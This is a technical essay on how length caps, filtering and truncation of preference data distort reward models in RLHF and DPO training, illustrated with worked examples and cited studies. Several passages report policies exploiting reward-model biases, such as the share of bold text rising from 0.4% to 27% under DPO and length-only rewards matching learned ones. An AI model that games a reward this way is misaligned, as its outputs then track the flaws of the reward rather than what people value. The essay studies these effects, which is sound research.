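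In case-control studies of rare diseases, epidemiologists deliberately select on the outcome, recruiting many of the people who have the disease and a small share of those who don't. Logistic regression still estimates every coefficient correctly except the intercept, as the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains. Fithian and Hastie describe how to correct the intercept by subtracting the term that the selection added. This result does not apply to the long-winner filter, because a reward gap has no intercept. Exchanging A and B must reverse the gap's sign, which rules out a constant term. The penalty from filtering therefore lowers the rewards of the long answers.

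Dropping pairs can do more damage if the model is also too simple. Fithian and Hastie describe a hypothetical population where eating oatmeal raises the risk of a disease for the 10% of people with a family history of it and lowers the risk for everyone else. A logistic regression that allows oatmeal only one effect gives it a coefficient of 1.4 in the whole population, so oatmeal looks harmful. In a sample with equal numbers of sick and healthy people, the coefficient is −0.83 and oatmeal looks protective. Sampling raised the log-odds of disease by the same amount for everyone. But people without a family history were so unlikely to fall ill in the whole population that they hardly influenced the first fit, and they have much more influence on the second. A length slope could change sign in the same way if length helps with some prompts and hurts with others, and the reward model doesn't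 distinguish those prompts well.

The accidental filter described earlier checks only the chosen text against the cap, so long answers remain in the data only as rejected answers. The added term for them is therefore log 0, or minus infinity. Training can always lower the loss by pushing the rewards of long answers down further, and how far they fall depends on when training stops and what else the model has learned.

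In some settings, statisticians can undo selection on the outcome using only the examples that remain. Daskalakis, Tzamos and colleagues (2020), in *Computationally and Statistically Efficient Truncated Regression*, showed how to recover the coefficients of a linear regression to any precision even if a filter removes 99% of the examples because of their outcomes. Their method requires knowing which outcomes the filter removes, and it assumes that the noise is normally distributed, because the shape of that distribution helps to reveal what is missing. A preference label has only two values and so has no comparable shape, which means developers need an outside estimate of the retention probabilities. They can't correct for a retention probability of zero, because no votes with that probability survive.

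### Difficulty that the data do not record

Selection can depend on the label even if nobody involved favors either answer. Suppose 200 people are asked to compare two long answers about tax law. Of the 100 who know the subject, 90 prefer A. The other 100 see little difference and would split evenly. If everyone votes, A wins by 140 to 60, which gives a reward gap of log(140/60) = 0.85.

Suppose that 80 of the people who see little difference skip the comparison because reading two long texts closely enough to choose isn't worth the effort. The remaining 20 still split evenly, so A now wins by 100 votes to 20, and the gap grows to log 5 = 1.61. In the retention formula, ρA is 100/140 = 0.71 and ρB is 20/60 = 0.33, so the added term is 0.76. Votes for B were more likely to disappear because most of them came from people who found the choice close.

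Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004), in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, argue that many selection biases in medicine share one causal structure, in which researchers restrict a study according to a variable that two others both influence. In one of their examples, a trial of HIV treatment, some treated patients leave because of side effects, and other patients leave because of severe immune damage. Among those who stay, treated patients therefore tend to have less immune damage than untreated ones, so they develop AIDS less often, and the treatment appears to work even if it does nothing.

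Annotators are more likely to skip comparisons that are long or difficult. The long comparisons that remain are therefore easier, on average, than they would be without skipping, so people seem more decisive about long answers than they really are. If annotators read short pairs to the end, only the reward gaps between long answers are inflated. The ranking doesn't change, but a policy trained on the inflated gaps will favor the preferred answer more strongly than the full set of votes would justify.

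Whether an inflated gap is a fault depends on whose preferences the reward is meant to reflect. The people who know tax law prefer A nine to one, a gap of 2.2, so skipping has moved the learned gap closer to expert opinion. A team that wants the reward to reflect experts might welcome this, but the model would be overconfident if the reward is meant to reflect the team's users. If experts are divided on a comparison, skipping can also make their opinion look settled.

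The added term is zero if the reward model can determine difficulty from the texts, because skipping then depends only on the model's inputs, as Zadrozny's first condition requires. In the tax example, difficulty depends on what each annotator knows, which the texts don't reveal. A team could record each annotator's expertise and use it to correct for skipping. Hernán and colleagues caution that researchers can never be sure they have recorded every factor that matters.

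### Why a narrower range weakens the correlation

A common test for length bias is to correlate rewards with lengths. A length cap affects this correlation even if the reward function stays the same, because it narrows the range of lengths.

Suppose the reward rises by 0.5 per thousand tokens at every length, and that other features, unrelated to length, add variation with a standard deviation of 1. If lengths are spread evenly from 0 to 4,000 tokens, their standard deviation is 1.15 thousand tokens. Length then contributes a standard deviation of 0.5 × 1.15 = 0.58 to the reward, and the correlation is

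0.58 / √(0.58² + 1²) = 0.50.

Under a cap of 1,000 tokens, the standard deviation of length is only 0.29 thousand tokens, and length contributes 0.14 to the spread in reward. The correlation falls to 0.14, and the share of the variation in reward that length explains falls from 25% to 2%. The length slope is 0.5 in both cases, so the reward model still gives a 4,000-token answer a lead of 1.5 over an equally good 1,000-token answer, and an 82% chance of winning. A team that looked only at the correlation might conclude that the cap had nearly eliminated the influence of length.

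College admissions are a familiar example of weak correlations in selected groups. Winship and Mare report that SAT scores poorly predict success among students within a college. An analysis that also modeled who applied, who was admitted and who enrolled found that the scores strongly predicted graduation. Colleges select students partly by their scores, which narrows the range of scores, and partly by qualities that researchers can't observe.

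The cap in the example changes the correlation but not the slope, so whether it causes "selection bias" depends on the measure. *A potential outcomes approach to selection bias* (2020) points out that definitions based on a change in association can give different answers for different measures of association.

A narrower range can also strengthen the correlation if the relationship is curved. With the reward of 2u − 0.5u² and the same variation from other features, the correlation is 0 for lengths up to 4,000 tokens, because the reward rises and then falls by the same amount. Under the 1,000-token cap, the reward only rises, and the correlation is 0.40.

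## Which kinds of answer disappear, and what the reward then favors

A length cap filters answers only by token count, but answers of different lengths usually come from different tasks. A question about a capital city needs one line, while a proof, a program or an essay may need several pages. Long answers also tend to have more headings, lists, caveats and worked steps. A cap can therefore change the mix of tasks and styles that the reward model learns from.

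### A change in the mix of tasks

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 pairs of answers to quick questions and 1,000 pairs of answers to detailed tasks. People prefer the longer answer in 45% of the quick pairs and 70% of the detailed ones, so the longer answer wins 57.5% of the time overall. A cap then removes 50 quick pairs and 850 detailed ones, regardless of which answer won. Among the 1,100 pairs that remain, the longer answer wins

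(950 × 0.45 + 150 × 0.70) / 1,100 = 48.4%

of the time, although nobody changed a single judgment. A reward model that knew only which answer was longer would give it a lead of 0.30 before filtering and a deficit of 0.06 afterwards.

For any pair of texts, the added term in the retention formula is still zero. Across the whole dataset, however, the cap keeps 46% of the longer answers' wins and 67% of their losses, because most of the wins came from detailed tasks. If a model can't tell the two kinds of task apart, the cap affects it the same way a label-dependent filter would.

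A length cap can change the reward for style in the same way. If headings help readers of detailed answers but annoy people who asked a quick question, a cap that removes mostly tasks that need detailed answers will lower the average reward for headings.

A length cap can also raise the learned reward for length. In most preference datasets the chosen answers are longer on average, but *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) reports that the rejected answers in the Skywork dataset are about 14% longer than the chosen ones. If the longer answer loses most often among Skywork's longest pairs, a cap would have this effect by removing those pairs.

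### When seeing the prompt helps

Real reward models take the prompt as input, so they can learn that people want brief answers to quick questions and full answers to detailed tasks. The cap in the example leaves both percentages unchanged, so a model that separates the tasks could still learn both. Its estimate for the detailed tasks would be less precise, because having 150 pairs instead of 1,000 would raise the standard error of the 70% figure from 1.4 to 3.7 percentage points.

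Seeing the prompt helps less if the prompt doesn't reveal the task. Suppose 300 of the detailed tasks have prompts that look like quick questions, such as "Explain inflation" from someone who wants an essay. Before filtering, the longer answer wins 50.8% of all the pairs with quick-looking prompts. If the cap removes 85% of these 300 pairs too, the figure falls to 46.1%.

The answers may supply some of the missing information. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) predicted preferences from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Adding the prompt to the embedded text did not improve the predictions. They suspect that answers often repeat the important details of the request, such as the budget for a trip to Rome. But they excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, where long worked solutions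 are common.

Even a model that recognizes every task can learn the wrong preference if the surviving pairs are unrepresentative. The 150 detailed tasks that remain are those with the shortest answers, and the example assumes that the longer answer wins 70% of these too. If these tasks need less explanation, the longer answer might win only 55% of them. The model could then apply that weaker preference to every detailed task, including those that need 4,000-token answers.

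### Length by task in public datasets

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports length statistics by task for 40,476 human comparisons collected by NVIDIA. Code has both the longest answers and the longest contexts (the prompt together with any earlier turns). The statistics are means and standard deviations in characters, so the share of texts above a cap has to be estimated. The last two columns of the table assume four characters per token, no relation between context length and answer length, and a log-normal distribution of total length, in which most texts are fairly short and a few are very long.

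| Data | Mean context (characters) | Mean answer (characters) | Estimated share over 1,024 tokens | Estimated share over 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2,545 | 1,734 | 38% | 11% |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 2,588 | 1,700 | 38% | 11% |
| Code | 3,343 | 2,101 | 53% | 17% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, an earlier dataset | 711 | 1,483 | 9% | Under 1% |

These are shares of texts, so the share of pairs lost would be at least as high. The estimates for code are probably too low, because code often has fewer characters per token than prose. At three characters per token, 69% of the code texts would exceed 1,024 tokens and 30% would exceed 2,048. The table omits the multilingual subset because a token covers far fewer characters in Chinese or Korean than in English.

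If pairs disappeared at the rates in the table, a cap of 1,024 tokens would reduce code from 27% of the three newer subsets to about 22%, or to 16% if a token averages three characters. This shift is much smaller than the one in the invented example. The cap's larger effect would be to remove long conversations from every subset. Answers in the new dataset are only slightly longer than in HelpSteer2-Preference, but the contexts are almost four times as long, which accounts for most of the difference between losing 9% and losing 38%. Wang and colleagues had already excluded some long conversations by limiting contexts to 2,000 words before anyone judged the answers.

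Answer length can differ more between sources than between tasks. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) combined several public sources into the dataset that Qi and colleagues later used. The dataset's two largest parts, both from the synthetic collection Magpie, have answers averaging 584 and 670 tokens. Half of the Magpie pairs concern mathematics and another 14% concern coding. Answers average 350 tokens in the safety pairs and 222 in OffsetBias, a set of pairs designed partly to counter the preference for long answers, in which the rejected answers look polished but contain errors.

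The safety and OffsetBias pairs make up 19% of the dataset. If a cap removed half of the other pairs and none of these, their share would rise to 31%. The reward model would then train on relatively more refusals of harmful requests and polished answers that were rejected, and fewer worked solutions. Developers can avoid much of this shift with a higher cap. The reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) had a limit of 16,000 tokens, which covered most of their training data.

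### Lists, bold text and emojis

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured how much preference models favor formatting when the content stays the same. They collected answers from seven language models, picked those with a given format, and removed it to create a second version, which gave them 200 pairs for each format. A preference model that didn't favor either version would choose each about half the time. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each preference model preferred the formatted version, with ties counted as half.

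| Preference model | Type | Bold text | Lists | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | Classifier | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% |
| OffsetBias-RM | Classifier | 77.5% | 84% | 28% |
| ArmoRM | Classifier that scores several qualities | 98% | 50.5% | 55% |
| Skywork-Critic | Generative judge | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Generative judge | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% |

OffsetBias-RM is a version of FsfairX trained further on data meant to remove biases. Its preference for bold text is weaker than FsfairX's, but its preference for lists is stronger, perhaps because the new data did not target formatting.

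A reward model can have strong preferences even when the imbalances in its training data are small. In the dataset used to train FsfairX, 2.4% of chosen answers contain bold text, compared with 1.7% of rejected ones. Emojis appear in 0.49% of chosen answers and 0.61% of rejected ones. FsfairX favored the answer with bold text almost every time, and the one without emojis in 85% of pairs. The imbalances may not be the only cause, since the underlying language model could already have associated bold text with good answers.

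In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested the role of the training data directly. They removed every pair containing the format being tested from a preference dataset, then added a few pairs in which the formatted version won. The reward model preferred lists 51% of the time without the added pairs, 71.5% when they made up 0.14% of the data, and 77.5% at 0.7%. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%. These changes required at most about 500 added pairs. Ordinary pairs would probably have a weaker effect, because the added pairs differed only in format and were made in the same way as the test pairs.

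Policies can exploit such preferences. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy in several rounds of DPO on its own answers, using a reward model that had learned to favor bold text and lists. The share of answers with bold text rose from 0.4% to 27%, and the share with lists rose from 27% to 56%.

Some of the preference for formatting reflects what people like. Movva and colleagues estimated how many features affected people's choices while holding the difference in length fixed. In data from LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, answers with headings, lists and bold text had a win rate 19 percentage points higher. In another dataset, answers in paragraphs won 48 percentage points less often than answers with bullet points, although an estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. Preferences about caveats differed between datasets. Annotators of HH-RLHF, an early dataset from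 Anthropic, disliked answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question, while those of PRISM, which covers contentious topics, disliked answers that asserted firm opinions. A length cap on a mixture of such datasets would give more weight to the annotators whose data contained shorter texts.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) also compared models with people. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one answer was structured, it won 65.5% of the time. The researchers then used a language model to add structure to answers while keeping other features similar. Preference models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. A length cap that made a reward model indifferent to lists could therefore move it away from people's preferences.

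None of these experiments varied a length cap, so we have to infer its effect on learned style. Of Zhang and colleagues' four datasets, the one with the longest answers also has the most lists and bold text, but different language models wrote each dataset's answers. If long answers within a dataset also contain more formatting, a cap would leave fewer comparisons that show when people like it. The learned reward would then depend more on the preferences in the remaining pairs or in the underlying language model. The reward for lists could rise or fall, depending on whether the short pairs favor them.

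The closest available test filtered pairs by format instead of length. Zhang and colleagues deleted every pair in which either answer contained a list or bold text, which removed 57% of the data. The reward model's preference for lists fell from 92.5% to 52.5%, and its preference for bold text fell from 89% to 49%. The model also became less accurate in all four categories of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Its safety score fell from 83.1% to 75.5%. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on a random 43% of the pairs, so it is unclear how much of these changes came from losing formatted answers and how much from having less data.

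### What the longest pairs contribute

Long pairs can also provide information about content. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary, concise and detailed answers from GPT-4, with GPT-4 as the judge. The detailed answers did best and the concise ones worst. But repeating an answer three times lowered its win rate below that of the original. The judge was responding to the added information, which repetition doesn't provide. A reward model trained without detailed answers has fewer chances to learn when extra information is worth the extra length.

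Qi and colleagues tested the value of long pairs more directly when they checked whether their data selection method worked only by favoring long answers. The method keeps the pairs with the smallest gap between the two answers' implicit DPO rewards. They trained copies of the same 2-billion-parameter language model as reward models, each on a different selection from about 77,000 Skywork pairs.

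| Training data | Overall RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 78.1% |
| 10% with the smallest reward gaps | 75.9% |
| Longest 10% | 73.0% |
| Random 10% | 71.9% |

The longest pairs were slightly more useful than random ones, but much less useful than those with small reward gaps. Their lead over random pairs was only 1.1 percentage points, which another random selection might erase. The longest 10% of pairs also contain more than 10% of the tokens, so the comparison doesn't show that long pairs are worth the extra computation. RewardBench, unlike Long-form RewardBench, isn't designed to test long answers, so it may miss some of what a reward model learns from long pairs.

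The results by category suggest that reasoning accuracy falls most when training data are scarce. The model trained on all pairs scored 83.5% on reasoning, compared with 63.4% for the random 10% and 61.4% for the pairs with small reward gaps. In the other three categories, the model trained on the small-gap pairs outscored the one trained on all pairs. A length cap that removes many worked solutions might therefore do the most harm in reasoning. However, some of the lost accuracy could come from failing to learn a formatting cue. Wang and colleagues point out that the correct mathematics answers in RewardBench put the result in a box, while the incorrect ones put it after a heading.

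Qi and colleagues kept the long pairs in their experiment, whereas a length cap keeps the short ones. To measure the harm from a cap that removes the longest 10% of pairs, a team would need to train one model on the shortest 90% and another on a random 90%, then compare the two models separately on short and long answers.

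## What cutting answers short does to the training signal

Cutting answers short keeps every pair, so the added term in the retention formula is zero. It harms the training signal because the label records a preference between two whole answers, but the reward model receives only part of them.

In an invented preference pair, the prompt is to calculate what a customer pays for an €80 jacket after a 25% discount, with 10% tax on the reduced price.

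| Text | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | Taking 25% off €80 leaves €60. The tax is 10% of €60, or €6, so you pay €66. | Taking 25% off €80 leaves €60. The tax is 10% of €80, or €8, so you pay €68. |
| First 11 words | Taking 25% off €80 leaves €60. The tax is 10% of | Taking 25% off €80 leaves €60. The tax is 10% of |

The annotator rejected the second answer because it applies the tax to the wrong amount. Once both answers are cut short, they are identical, so the pair has no effect on training.

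Suppose instead that the rejected answer starts with "Happy to help!" Its first 11 words now end at "The tax". The cut removes the error, but the texts still differ, so training lowers the reward for the greeting. Over many pairs this does little harm if greetings are equally common in right and wrong answers. But if one chatbot greets users and also makes more mistakes, so that its answers are preferred only 40% of the time, the reward model learns a penalty of log(60/40) = 0.41 for greetings. A policy could avoid the penalty by dropping the greeting while still taxing the wrong amount.

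The cut also means that a classifier's score comes from "of" or "tax" instead of the marker that ends a finished answer.

### An opening's reward is a forecast

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, worked out what a reward model learns from openings that inherit the labels of whole answers. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model,

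σ(r(a) − r(b)) = P(A beats B, given their openings a and b),

where A and B are whole answers in the training data. The reward of an opening is therefore a forecast of how well answers that start this way tend to do.

Nikulkov points out that such a forecast depends on which model writes the rest of the answer. If the training answers came from a weak model that usually gets the tax wrong, the opening "Taking 25% off €80" gets a low reward even when a stronger policy would finish the calculation correctly.

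Forecasting from openings also blurs differences between answers that start the same way. Suppose half the answers with a given opening continue well and earn a reward 2 higher than a rival answer's, while the other half continue badly and earn a reward 1 lower. The good ones win 88% of comparisons with the rival and the bad ones win 27%, for an average of 57%. A model trained on the openings learns a single reward gap of 0.30, which gives a policy no reason to prefer the good continuation, whereas a model trained on the whole answers can learn both gaps.

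### Unfinished answers

Recent reward models, including the 70-billion-parameter classifiers Wang and colleagues trained on their NVIDIA data, still take their score from the end marker. If software cuts every answer short, such a model trains only on scores from unfinished text and first processes an end marker when someone uses it to score a complete answer.

A length cap usually cuts only some answers, so in a pair with one answer over the cap, the long answer is unfinished and the short one is finished. If the long answer wins 60% of such pairs, the reward model can lower its loss by giving unfinished text a reward 0.41 higher than finished text. It might then give higher rewards to policy answers that stop mid-sentence because they reached the generation cap. If the long answer usually loses, the reward model could learn to give unfinished text lower rewards.

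Adding an end marker after the cut, as OpenRLHF does, puts the score back in its usual position but also marks an incomplete answer as finished. Cutting at the end of a paragraph at least leaves whole sentences. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues did this with prompts when they reproduced OpenAI's summarization work in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024). If a prompt exceeded 512 tokens, they removed the last paragraph of the Reddit post, which in one example shortened the prompt from 519 tokens to 449.

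Huang and colleagues also show how much the score from a reward model trained on whole answers can depend on the token at which it is read. In one summary ending "leave me alone?", the reward model's output was −3.93 at "me", −1.83 at "alone", 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65 at the end marker. In every model they trained, outputs before the end marker were almost always negative. If a policy's summary had no end marker, they replaced its score with a fixed penalty of −1.

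Rashid and colleagues proved that a model trained on whole answers can fit its data perfectly and still give any score to an answer's opening. A team that trains a model this way and then uses it to score cut answers therefore has no guarantee that the scores are meaningful.

Unfinished answers cause problems in policy training even without a learned reward. *DAPO* (2025) reports that the usual penalty for answers that hit the generation cap added noise to the reward. Leaving those answers out of the loss made training more stable and raised accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition.

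In DPO, the implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and cutting an answer short removes the end marker's term. The pair then provides no information about when to stop. Huang and colleagues describe a related failure in ordinary fine-tuning. If the end marker is also the padding token, the software ignores it during training, and the model often keeps writing summaries without stopping. Cutting is probably less harmful in DPO, because the policy starts from a model that has already learned to stop and the shorter pairs keep their end markers.

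### Keeping the start or the end

Whether to keep the start or the end of a long text depends on where the two texts in a pair differ. In HH-RLHF, the two texts in a pair share a conversation and differ only in the final reply, so keeping the start can remove both replies and leave two identical texts.

In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) tested whether a small classifier could identify the preferred reply from a language model's internal states, and counted how often cutting made the two replies in a pair identical. When replies were cut to their first 384 tokens, 649 of 8,000 test pairs (8.1%) were identical. The cut caused 615 of these, and the other 34 had been identical before it. Keeping the last 384 tokens instead left only those 34 identical. Higher limits also helped. On a separate set of 8,552 pairs, keeping the start made 125 pairs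 identical at 768 tokens and 68 at 1,024.

These counts understate the damage, because a pair can lose its decisive passage and still differ in its opening words. Identical pairs also affect measured accuracy. An earlier version of Kirin's analysis counted every identical pair as an error and put the classifier's accuracy at 56.5%. With half credit for ties, accuracy was 60.6%, the same as when Kirin kept the end. Restoring the missing replies therefore did not improve this rather weak classifier's overall accuracy once ties received half credit.

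Keeping the end preserves the conclusion and the end marker, so it would keep the decisive part of the jacket pair. However, it may remove the prompt or leave the two answers with different parts of it. A team can keep the prompts identical by shortening the shared prompt once, before attaching either answer, but that helps only if the answers fit.

When the TRL error that jdebaer reported erased a short answer, the software recorded that answer's log-probability as 0. If the same happened under the reference model, the answer's implicit reward was 0, and training compared the other answer with a constant instead of a second text.

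### Training on half of every answer

*Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) found that cutting answers short often does not hurt the reward model, contrary to what the arguments so far suggest. The researchers kept only the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of every answer in a dataset and trained a reward model on the shortened answers, starting from Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They did this with three common datasets, Skywork, UltraFeedback and a collection from the RLHFlow project. Most of these answers came from language models, which write from left to right, so the researchers repeated the experiment with SHP, in which people wrote the answers. The table gives overall RewardBench scores in percent.

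| Training data | Whole answers | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| RLHFlow | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 55.6 |
| SHP (human-written) | 70.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 67.1 |

Removing half of every answer lowered the score by at most 0.6 percentage points, and with RLHFlow data the score rose by 6.2 points. Qi and colleagues conclude that most of the evidence about which answer is better comes early in the answers. The results on human-written answers suggest that this is not only because of how language models write.

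Separate reward models trained on four UltraFeedback qualities, such as honesty and helpfulness, averaged 88% test accuracy with whole answers and with half answers, 79.5% with the first fifth, and 70.5% with the first tenth.

The overall scores hide large changes within RewardBench's four categories.

| Category | Skywork, whole | Skywork, first 40% | Skywork, first 25% | RLHFlow, whole | RLHFlow, first 50% |
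|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 80.7 | 70.4 | 59.8 | 95.5 | 93.0 |
| Chat Hard | 70.4 | 69.7 | 67.3 | 45.2 | 45.6 |
| Safety | 82.2 | 79.5 | 80.3 | 67.3 | 66.2 |
| Reasoning | 70.4 | 81.0 | 74.5 | 59.8 | 83.7 |

When the Skywork data was cut to 40%, the Chat score fell by 10 points, offsetting an 11-point gain in Reasoning. With RLHFlow data, the entire improvement came from Reasoning, where the score rose by 24 points.

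It would be surprising if a model learned to judge mathematics and code better by never seeing how a solution ends. The models trained on whole answers may instead have done unusually badly. In the data-selection experiment described earlier, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on all the Skywork pairs scored 83.5% on Reasoning and 78.1% overall, higher than any of the Skywork models here. Training on whole answers may also have taught models to favor the wrong presentation through the formatting cue in RewardBench's mathematics answers. Removing the ends of the training answers would remove that cue. Qi and colleagues did not test either explanation.

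The researchers used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the Skywork pairs with answers cut short, then used GPT-4o to compare the trained model's answers with those of a standard model. The win rates below are adjusted for length.

| DPO training data | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.5% |
| Whole answers | 24.9% |
| First 50% | 25.2% |
| First 40% | 24.9% |
| First 33% | 23.5% |
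| First 25% | 21.1% |

Training on half of each answer worked as well as training on the whole answer, while training on only the first quarter brought no benefit. But training on whole answers improved the win rate by only 3.5 points, so any harm from cutting them short would have been hard to detect in this test.

Qi and colleagues also compared an existing DPO model's predictions with its reference model's, token by token. The predictions differed most at the start of an answer and became more alike as it went on. When the DPO model wrote the opening and the reference model wrote the rest, the answers earned more reward for a given divergence from the reference model than answers from a mixture of the two models.

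Similar predictions later in an answer don't mean that people ignore the later text, because both models can continue an answer sensibly once it has a good opening. In the workshop version of their paper, Qi and colleagues acknowledge that limitations of DPO might explain some of the results, since the algorithm may fail to learn preferences about later tokens.

### Why a fixed cap is different

Qi and colleagues shortened every answer by the same proportion. A length cap, by contrast, leaves short answers whole and removes more from longer ones. If two answers have 900 and 300 tokens, keeping 40% of each leaves 360 and 120, so one is still three times as long as the other and both are unfinished. A cap of 400 tokens leaves 400 and 300, which removes most of the length difference and cuts off the ending of only the longer answer.

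A fixed cap on answer length could do less harm than the experiment's proportional cuts, or more. Answers in the two largest parts of the Skywork data average 584 and 670 tokens, so a cap of 1,024 would leave most of them whole, whereas keeping a quarter of each would leave about 150 tokens. But the same cap would remove 90% of a 10,000-token answer. We can't predict the effect of that cut from the low accuracy with the first tenth of UltraFeedback answers, because a tenth of a short answer may be a single sentence, while 1,024 tokens can hold a complete argument.

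*PS-PPO* (2026), a method for training policies on only part of each answer, cuts answers at random points because, according to its description, using one cut length for all answers introduces considerable bias, and later tokens can matter when a model corrects its own mistakes.

Most RewardBench answers are short, so we can also learn little from Qi and colleagues' scores about errors late in a long answer. Studying those errors requires tests that plant them at different positions. Qi and colleagues call training on cut data "shallow alignment" and warn that it may improve benchmark scores while moving models further from what people value.

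Later work by Nikulkov supports the view that openings are informative, at least for large models. He trained reward models on Skywork data with two extra loss terms. One pulls the score at every token toward the final score, and the other discourages jumps in score between neighboring tokens. His 32-billion-parameter model identified the better answer in 88.9% of pairs from the first halves, compared with 93.6% from the whole answers. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, accuracy at the halfway point was only 57.6%. However, all of these models were trained on whole answers, and Nikulkov limited answers to 1,024 tokens.

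Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) report contrary evidence in *From Outcomes to Processes*. They cut both answers in a pair at the same token position, which is closer to a length cap than cutting each answer to a fixed proportion. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, standing in for human judges, then chose between the shortened HH-RLHF answers. Their choices matched the labels for the whole answers less than 45% of the time at 5 tokens and less than 65% at 50 tokens, so many labels were wrong for the text that remained.

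They then further trained an existing 2-billion-parameter reward model on pairs of answers cut at random positions, keeping the original labels. To test it, they had a language model write 64 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. GPT-4 judged how often that answer won or tied against an ordinary answer from the same language model.

| Reward model | Answers by Llama-3.2-3B | Answers by Llama-3-8B |
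|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 71.7% | 70.3% |
| Trained on all cut pairs | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Trained on filtered and weighted cut pairs | 77.7% | 75.0% |

Training on all the cut pairs made the reward model worse at choosing whole answers. It also did worse in nine of the ten other comparisons, most of which used the reward to guide the language model as it wrote an answer.

For the last row of the table, Xie and colleagues used a larger reward model to score the openings. They removed every cut pair in which its scores contradicted the label, and gave more weight to those in which the scores clearly matched it. This removes many pairs like the one about the jacket, where the reason for the label comes after the cut. However, it doesn't recover the missing text, and it relies on a model that may score openings poorly.

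## Length bias in reward models and what a length filter does to it

When the longer answer wins most of the pairs in a dataset, reward models trained on it tend to favor length, and policies trained on those rewards write longer answers. A length filter removes some pairs where the longer answer won and some where the shorter one did, so its effect on this bias depends on which kind it removes more of.

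### Early measurements

Singhal and colleagues trained reward models, and then policies, from Llama-7B on three datasets. In WebGPT, people judged answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, the labels came from upvotes on technical answers. In RLCD, a language model wrote two replies to the same conversation. It was told to be unhelpful in one, and the other counts as preferred.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
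|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of training answers (tokens) | 169 | 236 | 45 |
| How often the longer answer is preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length, among eight answers to one prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average policy answer before and after training (tokens) | 100 and 230 | 203 and 257 | 59 and 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to longer answers | 2% | 53% | 27% |

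For the last row, the researchers grouped the policy's answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared rewards before and after training within each range. With WebGPT, almost all of the reward gain came from answers moving into longer ranges. The share of the gain within ranges is higher for Stack, but this is partly an artifact, because Stack answers were already close to the generation limit and had little room to grow.

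The datasets favor longer answers only mildly, but the reward models favor them strongly. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked each training pair's reward gap over several passes through the data. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. When the gap was large, the model had usually scored the longer answer higher, whether or not it ranked the pair correctly. A small number of easy pairs in which length predicts the winner may therefore have an outsized influence on the reward.

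The researchers then replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. Simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, compared the resulting policies with the starting model. The length-only policies won 56% of these comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained on the learned rewards won 58%, 58% and 63%, respectively.

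These judges may favor length themselves, but length alone did not determine their choices. Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. It was longer than the length-only policy's answer, but won only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD. The researchers suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to become more descriptive to produce longer answers.

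Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found in *Loose lips sink ships* that a reward model trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, also tended to score longer answers higher across 4,000 answers. But when Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model for harmlessness alone on Anthropic's data, its correlation with length was about −0.3. Refusals are short and usually harmless, so the direction of the bias depends on what the annotators had to judge.

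In many preference datasets, the chosen answer is more often the longer one. *OffsetBias* (2024) reports this imbalance in the training data of most of the judge models it examined. In the Skywork and OffsetBias datasets, however, the rejected answers tend to be longer. In the dataset analyzed in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the chosen answers average 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, too small a difference to predict which answer was chosen.

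### Reward models in 2026

Not all newer reward models favor longer answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on grade-school mathematics problems. For each problem, they had a Llama model write an incorrect answer (184 words on average), a correct one of similar length (171 words), and a wordier version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model without length bias would prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer was the shorter or the wordier version.

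An older reward model based on DeBERTa usually chose the correct answer when it was wordy, but did no better than chance when it was concise. Several newer models had the opposite bias, choosing the incorrect answer more often when the correct one was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected.

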